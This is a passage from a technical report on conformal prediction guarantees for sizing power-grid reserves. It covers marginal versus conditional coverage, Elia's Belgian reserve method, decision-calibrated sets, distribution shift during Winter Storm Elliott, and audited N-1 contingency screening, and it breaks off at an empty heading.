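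| Calibration scores | Score used as q | Standard deviation of coverage | Coverage that 95 in 100 calibration sets exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 99th | 1.0 points | 97.0% |
| 999 | 990th | 0.3 points | 98.4% |
| 9,999 | 9,900th | 0.1 points | 98.8% |

An operator that wants 95 per cent confidence that its own calibration set delivers at least 99 per cent coverage must use a higher score as its threshold. With 999 scores, this is the 995th. This stronger guarantee requires at least 299 scores, which is also the number of failure-free demands a tester needs for SIL 2, because both figures come from solving 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05. A supplier who quotes "99 per cent coverage" could mean either guarantee, so the purchase contract should specify which.

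All these figures assume that the scores are independent. A full year of half-hourly scores would then reduce the standard deviation to 0.08 percentage points, but if errors come in runs of ten, the year is equivalent to about 1,750 independent scores and the standard deviation is 0.24 points.

### Large misses and misses in storms

Coverage counts a shortfall of 1 megawatt the same as a shortfall of 3,000 megawatts. In the example, q would be 850 megawatts whether the nine highest calibration scores were all 860 or reached 5,000. The guarantee therefore limits how often the reserve runs out, but not how many customers lose power when it does.

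Misses can also fall together. Suppose that coverage is only 60 per cent in the stormiest 2 per cent of hours and 99.8 per cent in the rest. The average is still 99 per cent:

0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.998 = 0.990

In a year of 8,760 hours, about 175 are in the stormy group, and the reserve is too small in 70 of them. It is too small in only 17 of the other 8,585 hours. The supplier has kept its promise, but the reserve fails in four of every ten stormy hours, when power lines are also most likely to be down. Using the same threshold for all hours tends to produce this pattern, because calm hours make up most of the calibration set and forecast errors grow with the wind.

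A guarantee for each half-hour also does not carry over to all 48 half-hours of a day taken together.

### Why coverage cannot hold in every situation

The operator would prefer conditional coverage, a floor that holds separately for each situation x:

P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α for every x

Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that no useful method can give a distribution-free guarantee of coverage at each value x of the input X, meaning a guarantee that assumes nothing about the distribution of the data. When X is continuous, as wind speed and temperature are, any method with this guarantee must give ranges of infinite expected length at almost every x.

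The reason is that a finite data set contains too little information about any one exact situation. Two grids could be identical except when conditions are very close to a forecast wind speed of 17.31 metres per second at 4.2 degrees, where the second grid's imbalance is always 50,000 megawatts. If that region is small enough, 999 calibration half-hours will almost certainly include nothing from it, so both grids produce the same data and the method outputs the same range. To provide the required coverage in that region of the second grid, the range has to include 50,000 megawatts with a probability of almost 99 per cent. The same reasoning applies to any other number, so the range has to include practically every value.

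Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani (2021) considered a weaker condition, which requires coverage of 1 − α in every group of situations that makes up at least a share δ of the total, without naming the groups in advance. One crude solution is to raise marginal coverage to 1 − αδ. Even if every miss then fell into a single group of size δ, the miss rate in that group would be at most α. They proved that no distribution-free method can do much better. For 99 per cent coverage in every group that makes up at least 2 per cent of hours, the operator would need marginal coverage of 99.98 per cent. This requires at least 4,999 calibration scores, and with exactly that many the threshold is the largest error on record.

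These theorems concern guarantees made without assumptions. On a real grid, forecast errors at a wind speed of 17.3 metres per second probably resemble those at 17.5, and a forecaster that uses this similarity can come close to conditional coverage. But the claim then depends on the assumption that errors vary smoothly with wind speed, which the supplier should state.

### Partial remedies

The simplest remedy is to define the groups in advance and calibrate each one separately. The rank argument then applies within each group. The operator could put the half-hours with the strongest forecast winds in a storm group and set that group's threshold using only those half-hours. The groups must depend on information available in advance, so the operator can use forecast wind but not observed wind to define them.

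Each group needs its own calibration data. The stormiest 2 per cent of a year is 350 half-hours, for which the rule selects the third-largest error. These half-hours probably come from about a dozen storms, so they provide much less evidence than 350 independent observations would. With 50 groups instead of one storm group, some would have fewer than 99 scores, and the rule would give them an infinite reserve.

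Separate calibration becomes awkward when groups overlap, as storms and winter evenings do. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023) let the threshold vary with the situation and guarantee coverage over a chosen class of weighting functions. For any non-negative function w in the class, coverage is at least 1 − α when each situation x is weighted by w(x). If the class includes one function that equals 1 in storms and 0 otherwise, and another that does the same for winter evenings, the operator gets 99 per cent coverage in both groups. The class can also include smooth functions, such as one that increases with wind speed. It must be small compared with the calibration set, and the guarantee does not extend to groups outside it.

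Neither remedy limits the size of a miss. Conformal risk control does, by replacing the yes-or-no question of coverage with a loss that the engineers choose. Stratigakos, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-calibrated prediction sets for robust power system operations*, state the rule as choosing the smallest threshold ρ for which:

(n / (n + 1)) · R̂(ρ) + β / (n + 1) ≤ α

R̂(ρ) is the average loss on the calibration set when the threshold is ρ, and β is the largest possible loss. The expected loss on a new half-hour is at most α if the data are exchangeable, the loss never rises as the threshold grows, and the loss at the largest threshold is at most α. When the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the rule is the same as split conformal prediction. For 999 scores and an α of 0.01, it allows nine misses, so it again selects the 990th score.

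For reserves, the loss could be the number of megawatts by which the imbalance exceeds the reserve, capped at 1,000. An operator who tolerates an average loss of 1 megawatt per half-hour and has a year of calibration data needs a reserve whose average loss on those data is at most 0.94 megawatts. The remaining 0.06 allows for a new half-hour with the maximum loss. The cap is a weakness because a shortfall of 5,000 megawatts counts as 1,000. Raising it increases β, so the operator needs more data. The bound is also an average over calm and stormy hours.

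### How Belgium sizes its reserves

Elia, Belgium's transmission system operator, uses machine learning every day to meet the 99 per cent rule in Article 157. Until 2019 it fixed its upward frequency restoration reserve (FRR) once a year. Elia's *Dynamic dimensioning of the FRR needs* (2017) gives a reason to change this, which is that a few extreme imbalances in one unrepresentative week could raise the requirement for a whole year. The study also tested sorting conditions into risk groups by hand, but this could not reduce the reserve without seriously lowering reliability.

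The current method starts from two years of imbalances at quarter-hour intervals, about 70,000 records. According to the sizing rules published by Elia (2024), each record also has eight features that the operator can predict a day ahead, including wind and solar output, demand, temperature and the time of day. Elia then carries out these steps for each quarter-hour of the next day:

- It uses k-means, an algorithm that sorts records into clusters with similar features, to divide the history into 15 clusters, and finds the one that tomorrow's forecast conditions belong to.
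- It finds the 3,500 past quarter-hours whose features are nearest to tomorrow's.
- It pools the two selections and smooths their imbalances into a probability distribution. An explanatory note by Elia (2024) says that a record in both selections counts twice, since its relevance is more certain.
- It combines this with a distribution of sudden losses from power stations and the cable to Britain. The calculation assumes, for example, that a nuclear unit fails 1.6 times a year and that each failure affects the balance for eight hours.
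- It takes the 99th percentile for shortages and the 99th percentile for surpluses.

Elia compares the result with the biggest single loss that could occur and with the reserve that would have covered 99 per cent of the imbalances in the two-year record. It takes the highest of the three for each quarter-hour, then the highest quarter-hour value in each four-hour block, and finishes by 7 a.m. on the day before. If the combined method fails, Elia uses nearest neighbours alone, and if that fails too, a fixed monthly distribution.

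*Dynamic dimensioning approach for operating reserves*, by De Vos, Stevens and colleagues, reports the trial that led to this method. The trial used data from 2015 and the first half of 2016 for training and the following year for testing, with imbalances scaled to the wind and solar capacity expected in 2020. The coverage target was 99.9 per cent, stricter than the 99 per cent in the present rules. The fixed yearly reserve covered 99.93 per cent of periods, k-means 99.90 per cent and nearest neighbours 99.89 per cent. The fixed method needed 1,417 megawatts of upward reserve. On average, k-means needed 52 megawatts less and nearest neighbours 64 megawatts less. The paper estimated savings of 2.5 to 3 million euros a year, against costs of about 1 million.

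They also checked conditional coverage directly by comparing the fifth of periods with the highest estimated risk and the fifth with the lowest. For shortages, the fixed reserve covered 99.86 per cent of high-risk periods and 99.96 per cent of low-risk ones. K-means narrowed the gap, covering 99.89 and 99.91 per cent. These results don't fully support De Vos and colleagues' conclusion that the dynamic methods meet the target at any given moment. A fifth of a year is about 7,000 quarter-hours, so if each one counts once, the improvement from 99.86 to 99.89 per cent is about two quarter-hours. Nearest neighbours covered only 99.84 per cent of its own high-risk periods, no better than the fixed reserve. The evidence is better from a further test, which left out power station failures and lowered the target. At a target of 99 per cent, the dynamic method had a much larger advantage in high-risk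 periods.

#### A coverage target without a conformal proof

K-means sizing closely resembles group-wise calibration. If Elia fixed the clusters using older data and applied the rank rule within each cluster, it would have a coverage guarantee for every cluster, assuming the records are exchangeable. The clusters average nearly 4,700 records, enough for a 99 per cent target. Elia's actual method differs in several ways that a proof would have to address.

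The rank argument requires the new quarter-hour and the old ones to be interchangeable, but the nearest neighbours are selected around tomorrow's conditions, so tomorrow is at the centre of the group and the past records are spread around it. Elia also removes some records before it fits the distribution, including periods with large outages, exceptional events such as a failure of the link between electricity markets, and missing data. It adds outages back through assumed failure rates, but not the exceptional events. It also leaves out sudden shutdowns of offshore wind farms in storms, because storms are predictable some hours ahead and it has separate procedures for them. The 99 per cent therefore does not apply to every quarter-hour the engineers will face.

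The 99 per cent floor from the historical record is simpler to justify, because it amounts to split conformal prediction with a forecaster that always predicts zero. With 70,000 records, the "+ 1" moves the threshold by only one rank. If imbalances were exchangeable over time, this floor alone would give approximately 99 per cent marginal coverage in each direction. However, at the regulator's request, Elia calculates the floor after subtracting imbalances that were offset by those of neighbouring countries, and such offsetting may not be available tomorrow.

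According to the explanatory note, the learned estimate for shortages is typically below either the largest single loss or the historical floor, so the floors often determine the result. The machine learning matters more for surpluses, particularly when the cable to Britain is importing and its failure could not cause a surplus. Taking the highest of several numbers makes coverage above 99 per cent likely, but it adds a safety margin of unknown size and does not prove a bound.

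#### How Elia checks the result

Elia checks whether the reserves were adequate by looking at the control error, the imbalance that remains after it has activated them. European law limits how often this error may leave a narrower and a wider band. According to provisional figures for 2018 in the explanatory note, the error was outside the narrower band for 2,476 quarter-hours, with 10,512 permitted, and outside the wider band for 614, with 1,752 permitted. Elia reports on the error to the Belgian regulator monthly and yearly. Operators across the EU also supply data for a yearly report, the latest being ENTSO-E's *Load Frequency Control Annual Report 2025* (2026).

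Elia also uses the control error to adjust the size of the part of the reserve that responds automatically. A model of 400 small decision trees predicts the 99th percentile of the need for every five minutes. Elia averages these predictions over the period it is sizing and multiplies the average by two factors, each between 0.8 and 1.2, that reflect performance in the past year and the past month. The average is too low to give 99 per cent coverage in the riskier five-minute periods, whose 99th percentiles are higher.

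Customers need a small control error, but control error does not measure coverage. Elia's *Consultation report* attributes acceptable control quality partly to cancelling imbalances with other countries and to dispatch procedures. The error can be small even when the imbalance exceeds the reserve, if a neighbour has an opposite imbalance, and a slow response can cause a large error despite ample reserve. To check coverage, Elia would have to count the quarter-hours in which the imbalance exceeded the reserve requirement. At 99 per cent coverage, there should be no more than about 350 a year in each direction. A separate count for windy periods would show whether they are concentrated there.

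The right target also depends on the grid. In the Nordic countries, an analysis for the regional sizing of reserves found that targets of 99 per cent or less consistently threatened security limits, according to *Explanatory document RCC sizing 2026* (2026) from ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators. The Nordic operators chose 99.5 per cent. Regional sizing does not replace the Article 157 calculation, which ACER (2026) leaves to the operators of each control area.

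### Calibrating on decisions instead of coverage

Stratigakos and colleagues observe that coverage can be more than an operator needs. In their problem, an operator schedules power stations and reserve capacity 15 minutes ahead without knowing exactly how much several wind farms will produce. A forecaster provides a set of possible wind outputs, and the operator finds the cheapest schedule that respects every limit on reserves and transmission lines for all outputs in the set. If the set has 95 per cent coverage, the schedule respects the limits at least 95 per cent of the time. But the schedule often also respects them for outputs outside the set, so the operator pays for more protection than it asked for.

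Conformal risk control therefore calibrates the size of the set by whether the resulting schedule breaks a limit. The loss is 1 if the schedule breaks a limit and 0 otherwise. A neural network learns the centre and shape of the set from training data. For each calibration quarter-hour and each of 40 candidate sizes, the computer solves the scheduling problem and checks the schedule against the wind output that occurred. 1,500 calibration quarter-hours require solving up to 60,000 scheduling problems.

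The method requires a loss that never rises as the set grows, but this loss can rise because a larger set leads to a different schedule, which may fail for a wind output that the previous schedule handled. The paper corrects for this by counting a violation at a given size if one occurs at that size or any larger size. If three increasing sizes give the results "no violation, violation, no violation", the corrected sequence is "violation, violation, no violation". The corrected loss never rises with size and is never below the true loss, so a bound on it also bounds the true violation rate.

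The method was tested on a small grid with five nodes and two wind farms, and on a standard test grid with 73 nodes, 120 lines and four wind farms. The wind data came from the first five months of 2020, with about 5,000 quarter-hours for training and validation, 1,500 for calibration and 4,400 for testing. Both grids were tested at six targets from 70 to 95 per cent. On the small grid, calibrating on coverage overshot the target by an average of 8.5 percentage points, and calibrating on decisions overshot it by 4.0. Their costs differed by 0.7 per cent. On the larger grid, the average distance from the target was 12.0 points when calibrating on coverage and 6.8 when calibrating on decisions, and the coverage-based schedules cost about 5 per cent more.

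The table gives results for the larger grid at the 95 per cent target. The "adaptive" sets change shape with current conditions.

| Set | Calibrated on | Limits respected | Coverage | Cost per quarter-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoid, adaptive | decisions | 94.41% | 88.88% | $44,810 |
| Ellipsoid, adaptive | coverage | 95.95% | 95.70% | $47,910 |
| Ellipsoid, fixed shape | decisions | 94.66% | 86.89% | $44,490 |
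| Ellipsoid, fixed shape | coverage | 95.83% | 95.63% | $47,720 |
| Polyhedron, adaptive | decisions | 96.17% | 88.75% | $45,350 |
| Polyhedron, adaptive | coverage | 98.48% | 95.24% | $47,940 |

Both ellipsoids fell short of the target when calibrated on decisions. The adaptive ellipsoid also missed the 90 per cent target, reaching 89.92 per cent. At the 95 per cent target, its schedule broke a limit in about 246 test quarter-hours, compared with the 220 allowed. No coverage-based schedule fell short of any target on either grid.

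The shortfalls are consistent with the theorem, which bounds the average over many calibration and test sets. With 1,500 independent calibration points and a 95 per cent target, results commonly vary by about 0.6 points, which is also the size of the largest shortfall. However, the theorem's assumptions may not have held. For some settings on the larger grid, no schedule could satisfy every limit for the whole set, so the authors let the solver relax the limits at a high penalty. They acknowledge that this may invalidate the guarantee, although it happened in only a few cases.

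The coverage figures also cast doubt on exchangeability. On the larger grid, sets calibrated for 70 per cent coverage achieved between 76 and 80 per cent, although with 1,500 independent scores coverage would normally be within 2 or 3 points of the target. Either the test weeks were easier to forecast than the calibration weeks, or neighbouring quarter-hours were so similar that their 1,500 scores held only as much information as far fewer independent ones. The error happened to be on the safe side here. The paper recommends recalibrating periodically in service.

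Calibrating on decisions saves the operator money by removing much of the spare protection that lets the coverage-based schedule absorb some error in the assumptions. The resulting guarantee also depends on the network model and the rule for activating reserves, because both determine what counts as a violation during calibration. If the operator changes either, it has to calibrate again.

The experiments test coverage only up to 95 per cent, well below what the European rule requires. At 99 per cent, the method would allow at most 14 violations among the 1,500 calibration quarter-hours, and all of them could occur in a single afternoon.

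## Keeping coverage valid when conditions change

Coverage guarantees depend on exchangeability, which infrastructure data violate in several ways. Some methods still provide a guarantee, but it is weaker or depends on a different assumption. The most robust method is to check a fresh random sample of current cases, but this is impossible for a forecast of tomorrow's demand.

### Why infrastructure data are not exchangeable

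Seasons are the simplest reason conditions change. If engineers calibrate a forecaster on data from April to September, its threshold reflects mild weather, and its errors in January will probably be larger. Calibrating on a full year corrects the average coverage over the year but not the coverage in January. New equipment causes lasting changes. Rooftop solar panels, for example, reduce the midday demand the grid has to meet. Extreme weather creates conditions with few or no examples in the calibration set.

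An attacker who falsifies measurements chooses when the errors occur and in which direction, so the errors need not resemble past ones. Even without an attack, a learned controller can cause a similar problem, called controller-induced shift. If the controller saves money by running power lines closer to their limits, it takes the grid to operating points that human operators used to avoid, and error rates measured when they ran the grid no longer apply.

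### Forecast errors in Winter Storm Elliott

Winter Storm Elliott crossed the eastern United States in December 2022. Many grid operators there aim to keep the error in their short-term demand forecasts near or below 3 per cent, according to FERC and NERC's *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023). PJM, which runs the grid for more than 65 million people, met this target for daily peak demand on all but one day from 1 to 23 December. The exception was evidently 23 December, when PJM forecast about 127,000 megawatts and demand reached about 136,000, according to the American Public Power Association. That forecast was 6.6 per cent too low. A forecast PJM had made some days earlier was 14 per cent too low, according to E&E News' *Why the U.S. needs a grid that's 'bigger than the weather'*.

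If PJM had claimed 95 per cent coverage for a range of plus or minus 3 per cent, its record for those 23 days would have supported the claim. Its forecast error stayed within that range on 22 days and exceeded it only on the day when accuracy mattered most. Other operators also underestimated demand. One day-ahead forecast for 23 December was as much as 11.6 per cent too low, according to a regulators' presentation quoted by Power Magazine.

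At the worst point of the emergency, 90,500 megawatts of generating capacity was unexpectedly out of service, and operators in the south-east cut off more than 5,400 megawatts of demand in total. Forecast errors were not the main cause, but the cold both raised demand and stopped power stations, so two kinds of error occurred together. A reserve calculation with fixed failure rates for power stations, like Elia's in Belgium, does not allow for this.

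Adding a fixed allowance for cold weather would not have solved the problem either. RTO Insider's *Winter Storm Fern* (2026) reports that PJM overestimated demand during a January 2026 storm, again with relatively high errors. A September 2026 FERC review found that the grid performed well that winter but listed load forecasting among the things to improve.

### Four ways to deal with shift

| Method | Main assumption | Price |
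|---|---|---|
| Weighting by a likelihood ratio | Only the mix of conditions has changed, and engineers know how | Fewer effective data and often wider ranges |
| Fixed weights and a bound on the loss | Change is small or slow | A loss of coverage that engineers usually cannot calculate |
| Adaptive conformal inference | The operator learns each outcome before the next forecast | A long-run average only, and sometimes infinite ranges |
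| Fresh labelled audits | Engineers can find the true answer for a random sample of current cases | New labels in every period |

#### Weighting by a known likelihood ratio

Sometimes only the mix of conditions changes. Storms may become more frequent, for example, while forecast errors within a storm stay as large as before. Angelopoulos and colleagues use the term covariate shift for cases where the distribution of the inputs X changes but the distribution of the outcome Y for a given X does not. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) shows how to restore coverage in this case. Engineers weight each calibration score by the probability of its conditions in the new period divided by their probability in the calibration period. They then choose the threshold so that the scores up to it carry at least 1 − α of the total weight, which includes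 the weight of the new half-hour.

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 calibration half-hours are stormy, and that 20 per cent of next month's will be. Each stormy score gets a weight of 0.20/0.02, or 10, and each calm score gets 0.80/0.98, or about 0.82. The 20 stormy scores together now carry a fifth of the total weight. For a new stormy half-hour and a 99 per cent target, the threshold is the largest error in the whole calibration set.

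Weighting the scores means the guarantee is effectively based on less data. A common rule of thumb estimates the effective sample size as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, which here reduces 1,000 scores to about 377. Actual coverage then varies more from one calibration set to another, as *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) points out.

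*KMM-CP* (2026) notes that the guarantee is exact when engineers know the ratio. They usually have to estimate it, and a poor estimate can reduce coverage even if conditions have not changed. The calibration set must also contain the new conditions. If no past half-hour was as cold as tomorrow will be, the method has no comparable data to weight more heavily. It also fails if a new data centre changes how much electricity customers use at a given temperature, because this changes the distribution of Y given X.

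#### Bounds on the coverage lost to drift

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, do not require engineers to know what has changed. Engineers fix the weights in advance, usually giving recent data more weight, and the theorem limits how much coverage they can lose:

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢ · dᵢ

Here w̃ᵢ is the share of the total weight on past half-hour i, and dᵢ measures how much the joint distribution of the scores changes if half-hour i and the new half-hour are swapped. dᵢ is a total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities of the same event under two distributions. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. If the data are exchangeable, every dᵢ is zero and the full guarantee holds for any weights.

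If the data are independent, their distribution moves by at most ε per half-hour, and each step into the past multiplies the weight by ρ, the loss of coverage is at most 2ε/(1 − ρ). A 99 per cent target needs a ρ above 0.99, or the threshold is infinite. For this target, a loss of one percentage point would double the permitted misses from 1 to 2 per cent. Keeping the loss within that limit with ρ = 0.999 requires an ε of at most 0.000005, which allows the distribution to move by only about 0.09 in a year. The change from summer to winter alone could easily exceed this.

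After a sudden change, the loss of coverage is at most ρᵏ, where k is the number of half-hours since the change. One day after a large data centre connects, this bound is 95 percentage points, so the guarantee is useless. The bound takes 4,603 half-hours, or about 96 days, to fall below one point. A smaller ρ would make it fall faster but would also reduce the effective sample size. These are worst-case figures, and the actual loss may be much smaller.

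Barber and colleagues tested the method on half-hourly electricity data from two Australian states between 1996 and 1999, predicting how much power flowed from one state to the other. They used only the data from 9 a.m. to noon, a total of 3,444 time points. With a 90 per cent target, ordinary conformal prediction covered 85.2 per cent of outcomes, and most of the shortfall occurred in a long noisy stretch in the middle. Weights with ρ = 0.99 raised coverage to 89.0 per cent and made the ranges about 7 per cent wider. When the regression model also gave more weight to recent data, coverage was 89.3 per cent and the ranges were narrower than the original ones. When they randomly shuffled the data, ordinary conformal prediction reached 89.9 per cent, which indicates that the order of the data caused the earlier shortfall.

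The main difficulty is that engineers usually cannot calculate the distances in the bound. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) says they are impractical to estimate without the probability densities, and proposes other bounds that use unlabelled data. The problem is worse if the weights depend on the data. According to *Drift-Aware Spectral Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Streaming Data* (2026), the distances then depend on the weights too, and nobody can compute them from a single stream of observations. A supplier who cites the theorem should therefore state and justify the assumed rate of change in conditions. Barber and colleagues add that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee coverage if new data bear no resemblance to the old.

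#### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the error budget after each outcome instead of modelling the shift. The forecaster builds its range for period t using a working value αₜ in place of α, and then updates it:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

The value errₜ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 if it fell inside. A miss lowers αₜ, which widens the next range, while a hit narrows it slightly. The step size γ controls how large these adjustments are. Gibbs and Candès used 0.005, because larger steps adapt faster but make the width of the ranges less stable.

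After T periods, the share of misses satisfies:

|misses/T − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

The proof uses only arithmetic. If αₜ falls below zero, the range becomes infinite, so a miss is impossible and αₜ rises again. If αₜ goes above one, the range is empty, so a miss is certain and αₜ falls. αₜ therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Since αₜ₊₁ equals α₁ plus γ times the number of misses allowed so far minus the actual number, that difference is bounded too. The bound holds for any data, even if an adversary chooses the outcomes.

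For a 99 per cent target and a γ of 0.005, the right-hand side is 199/T. Over a year of 17,520 half-hours, the bound therefore allows up to 374 misses, compared with the target of 175. As with marginal coverage, all the misses could fall in the worst weather.

A shorter sequence shows how this happens. Let the target be 90 per cent, so α and α₁ are both 0.1, and let γ be 0.005. A five-hour storm falls in the middle of 100 half-hours, and every forecast error during the storm is larger than any in the calibration set. The forecaster covers every calm half-hour.

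| Half-hours | Weather | Misses | αₜ before and after | Miss rate so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–45 | calm | 0 | 0.1000 → 0.1225 | 0% |
| 46–55 | storm | 10 | 0.1225 → 0.0775 | 18% |
| 56–100 | calm | 0 | 0.0775 → 0.1000 | 10% |

The forecaster meets its 90 per cent coverage target exactly, but its coverage during the storm is zero. The ten misses raise the threshold only from about the 88th to the 92nd percentile of past errors.

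With a 99 per cent target, the same step size has nearly the opposite effect. Two misses in a row lower αₜ from 0.01 to 0.0001, which makes the threshold the largest error on record. A third miss makes the range infinite for the next 97 half-hours, or about two days. No operator can buy infinite reserve, and the proof no longer holds if the operator caps the reserve.

Adaptive thresholds can also update too late to help with reserves. An operator who buys tomorrow's reserve this morning will not see tomorrow's errors until it is too late to change the purchase. If the storm lasts only a day, the threshold updates after it is over. Elliott's two coldest days had one daily peak each, so an adaptive threshold for those forecasts could at most have used the error on the first peak to adjust for the second.

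Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock-market volatility, where it kept coverage near 90 per cent through the 2008 financial crisis. But they measured coverage over windows of 500 trading days, much longer than any storm. A follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), gives bounds for shorter periods without needing to know the size of the shift in advance. To turn these into bounds on coverage, it assumes that coverage varies smoothly with αₜ. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) also revises past errors so that the ranges adapt sooner, but it still guarantees coverage only over the long run.

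### Data that an attacker has altered

If an attacker can lower m of the calibration scores, the threshold can fall by up to m places in the original ranking. With 999 scores and a 99 per cent target, lowering ten scores can move the threshold from the 990th score to the 980th. Coverage then falls to 98 per cent, which doubles the miss rate. High targets are especially vulnerable because few scores lie above the threshold. Barber and colleagues analyse a related case, in which an adversary may supply a small share of the data. Their bound multiplies the miss rate instead of adding to it, which is an advantage when α is small.

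An attacker can also alter the inputs while the forecaster is in use. If engineers can prove that the possible changes move the forecast by at most 40 megawatts, they can keep the guarantee by raising the threshold by 40 megawatts, from 850 to 890 in the earlier example. Adversarially robust conformal prediction is based on this idea. It requires a limit on the attack, which does not exist when an attacker fully controls a weather feed.

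Adaptive conformal inference does not remove this weakness. If the attacker falsifies the recorded outcomes, the bound applies to the recorded misses, not the real ones. Even if the records are accurate, the attacker can concentrate the permitted misses in the hours when they do the most harm.

### When the controller causes the shift

Running a controller can invalidate the conformal prediction safety margin it was designed with. Engineers run the plant under an existing controller, measure the error of their learned model of the plant, and use a conformal threshold r on that error as the safety margin for a new controller. But the new controller takes the plant to different states, where the model's error may be larger than r. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which this change of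 controller makes a safe system unsafe.

In their example, the state x must stay at or above zero. The learned model predicts that a positive control input u makes x rise, but in the real plant it makes x fall. The old controller always applies a negative input, so x rises and every run is safe. The model's large errors on these runs produce a large margin r. This margin makes the new controller apply an input of at least r when x reaches zero, to push x up. In the real plant, that input pushes x below zero. The model's error there is at least 2r, twice what the margin allows for.

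Neither more data from the old controller nor weighting would have helped, because that controller never applied a positive input. Adaptive conformal inference would respond only after errors had occurred, and Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues note that it generally gives no probabilistic guarantee for control. They change the controller in stages. After each stage, they collect new data and enlarge the margin by the most that the model's error could grow in the next change. This requires analysing how sensitive the plant's path is to the controller. Other methods limit how far a new controller may depart from a trusted one.

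### Auditing the screening of line outages

Grid operators must often check that the network would survive the loss of any single component, a condition called N-1 security. For each possible line outage, they can calculate the resulting flows and check whether any other line would overload. Doing the full calculation for every outage after every proposed control action is slow, so operators use a fast linear estimate to skip outages that look safe. In *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift*, Manoharan (2026) proposes a way to bound how many of the skipped outages are unsafe.

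For each control decision, the method takes these steps:

1. **Score.** The linear estimate gives every outage a danger score.
2. **Audit.** The computer draws a random sample of the outages without regard to their scores and runs the full calculation on each.
3. **Set the threshold.** It considers score thresholds from the strictest to the loosest. At each one, it uses the audited outages below the threshold to calculate an upper confidence limit on the share of all outages below it that would overload a line. It stops at the first threshold where this limit exceeds the budget α, and keeps the one before.
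4. **Check the rest.** It runs the full calculation on every outage above the threshold and skips the unaudited ones below it.

The upper limit is the Clopper–Pearson limit, a standard exact bound on a rate. Suppose the audit includes 30 outages below a threshold. At 90 per cent confidence, the limit is 7.4 per cent if none of them would overload a line, 12.4 per cent if one would, and 16.8 per cent if two would. A budget of 15 per cent therefore allows at most one outage that would overload a line among the 30.

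#### Why the proof does not need an accurate estimate

The proof treats the outages, their scores and their true results as fixed, so only the draw of the audit is random. A uniform random sample gives valid information about the share of unsafe outages in a group, however the group was formed. If the fast estimate is poor, unsafe outages get low scores, the audit finds some of them and the threshold becomes stricter. The operator then needs more computing time, and in the worst case runs every calculation. Each audit uses the current operating point, so it remains valid even if a new controller has made that point unlike any in the past.

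Testing many thresholds gives more chances to accept a bad one by luck. The fixed order prevents this because a mistake is possible only if the first bad threshold in the sequence passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ (10 per cent here). *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) uses this result in its general framework for setting thresholds.

But the rule, taken literally, could stop before it saves any work. If the scores are all different, the strictest threshold has only one outage below it, and an audit of one outage cannot meet the budget. So the sequence has to start at a looser threshold, which engineers should choose from the scores before they see any audit results.

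The smallest useful audit follows from the earlier formula for a clean test record, with the budget α as the failure rate and δ in place of 5 per cent:

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

At 90 per cent confidence, this gives a minimum of 15 audited outages for a budget of 15 per cent, 22 for 10 per cent and 45 for 5 per cent. All of them must lie below the threshold and be safe. In the experiments, the method chose the best of eight audit sizes after seeing the results. Allowing for this choice raises the minimum for a 15 per cent budget from 15 to 27. A budget of 1 per cent needs at least 230 audited outages, more than the 173 possible line outages on the smallest grid in the study.

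#### Results on the test grids

Manoharan used three public test grids with 118, 300 and 1,354 nodes, a budget of 15 per cent and 90 per cent confidence. Most of the tests created a shift by changing the load. On the smallest and largest grids, thresholds calibrated on historical data then failed, and between 50 and 86 per cent of the outages they skipped were unsafe. Adaptive conformal inference could not get that rate below about 50 per cent on the largest grid. Under stress, the fast estimate predicted no overload for 97 per cent of the unsafe outages there, so no threshold could separate them from the safe ones. The only way to avoid the errors was to skip no outages, which is the counterpart of an infinite range.

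The table compares methods on the largest grid.

| Screening method | Unsafe share of unchecked outages | Full calculations, as a share of all outages |
|---|---|---|
| Skip what the estimate predicts to be safe | 33.5% | 1% |
| The same with a 10% margin | 33.6% | 1% |
| Threshold calibrated on past data | 67.1% | 0% |
| Check the highest scores, up to the same cost as the audited method | 6.8% | 47% |
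| Audited method | 1.1% | 47% |

Checking the outages with the highest scores also met the budget, but an operator would not have known in advance how many to check. The paper is inconsistent about the share of outages its own method had to check on this grid, giving 47 per cent in two tables and 23 per cent in another. On the other two grids, the method had to check 71 and 25 per cent. With a stricter budget of 5 per cent, it had to check every outage on the smallest grid.

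The guarantee allows up to 10 per cent of control decisions to exceed the budget. In windows of about 1,000 outages each, 5.8 per cent did so on the smallest grid and none did on the others. With one operating point per window, no window exceeded it in nearly 400,000 trials.

A separate test on the 300-node grid examined shift caused by a change of controller. The old operator spread generation in fixed proportions. The new controller minimised cost and ignored what would happen if a line failed, which raised the share of unsafe outages from 30 to 61 per cent. A threshold calibrated under the old operator let through 16.6 per cent of the unsafe outages, slightly over the budget, and required 54 per cent of the full calculations. Adding audits brought the rate down to 4.3 per cent, within the budget, but still required 84 per cent of the calculations. The old threshold exceeded the budget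 by much less here than in the load tests, so this test is weaker evidence against that threshold.

#### Limits of the audited guarantee

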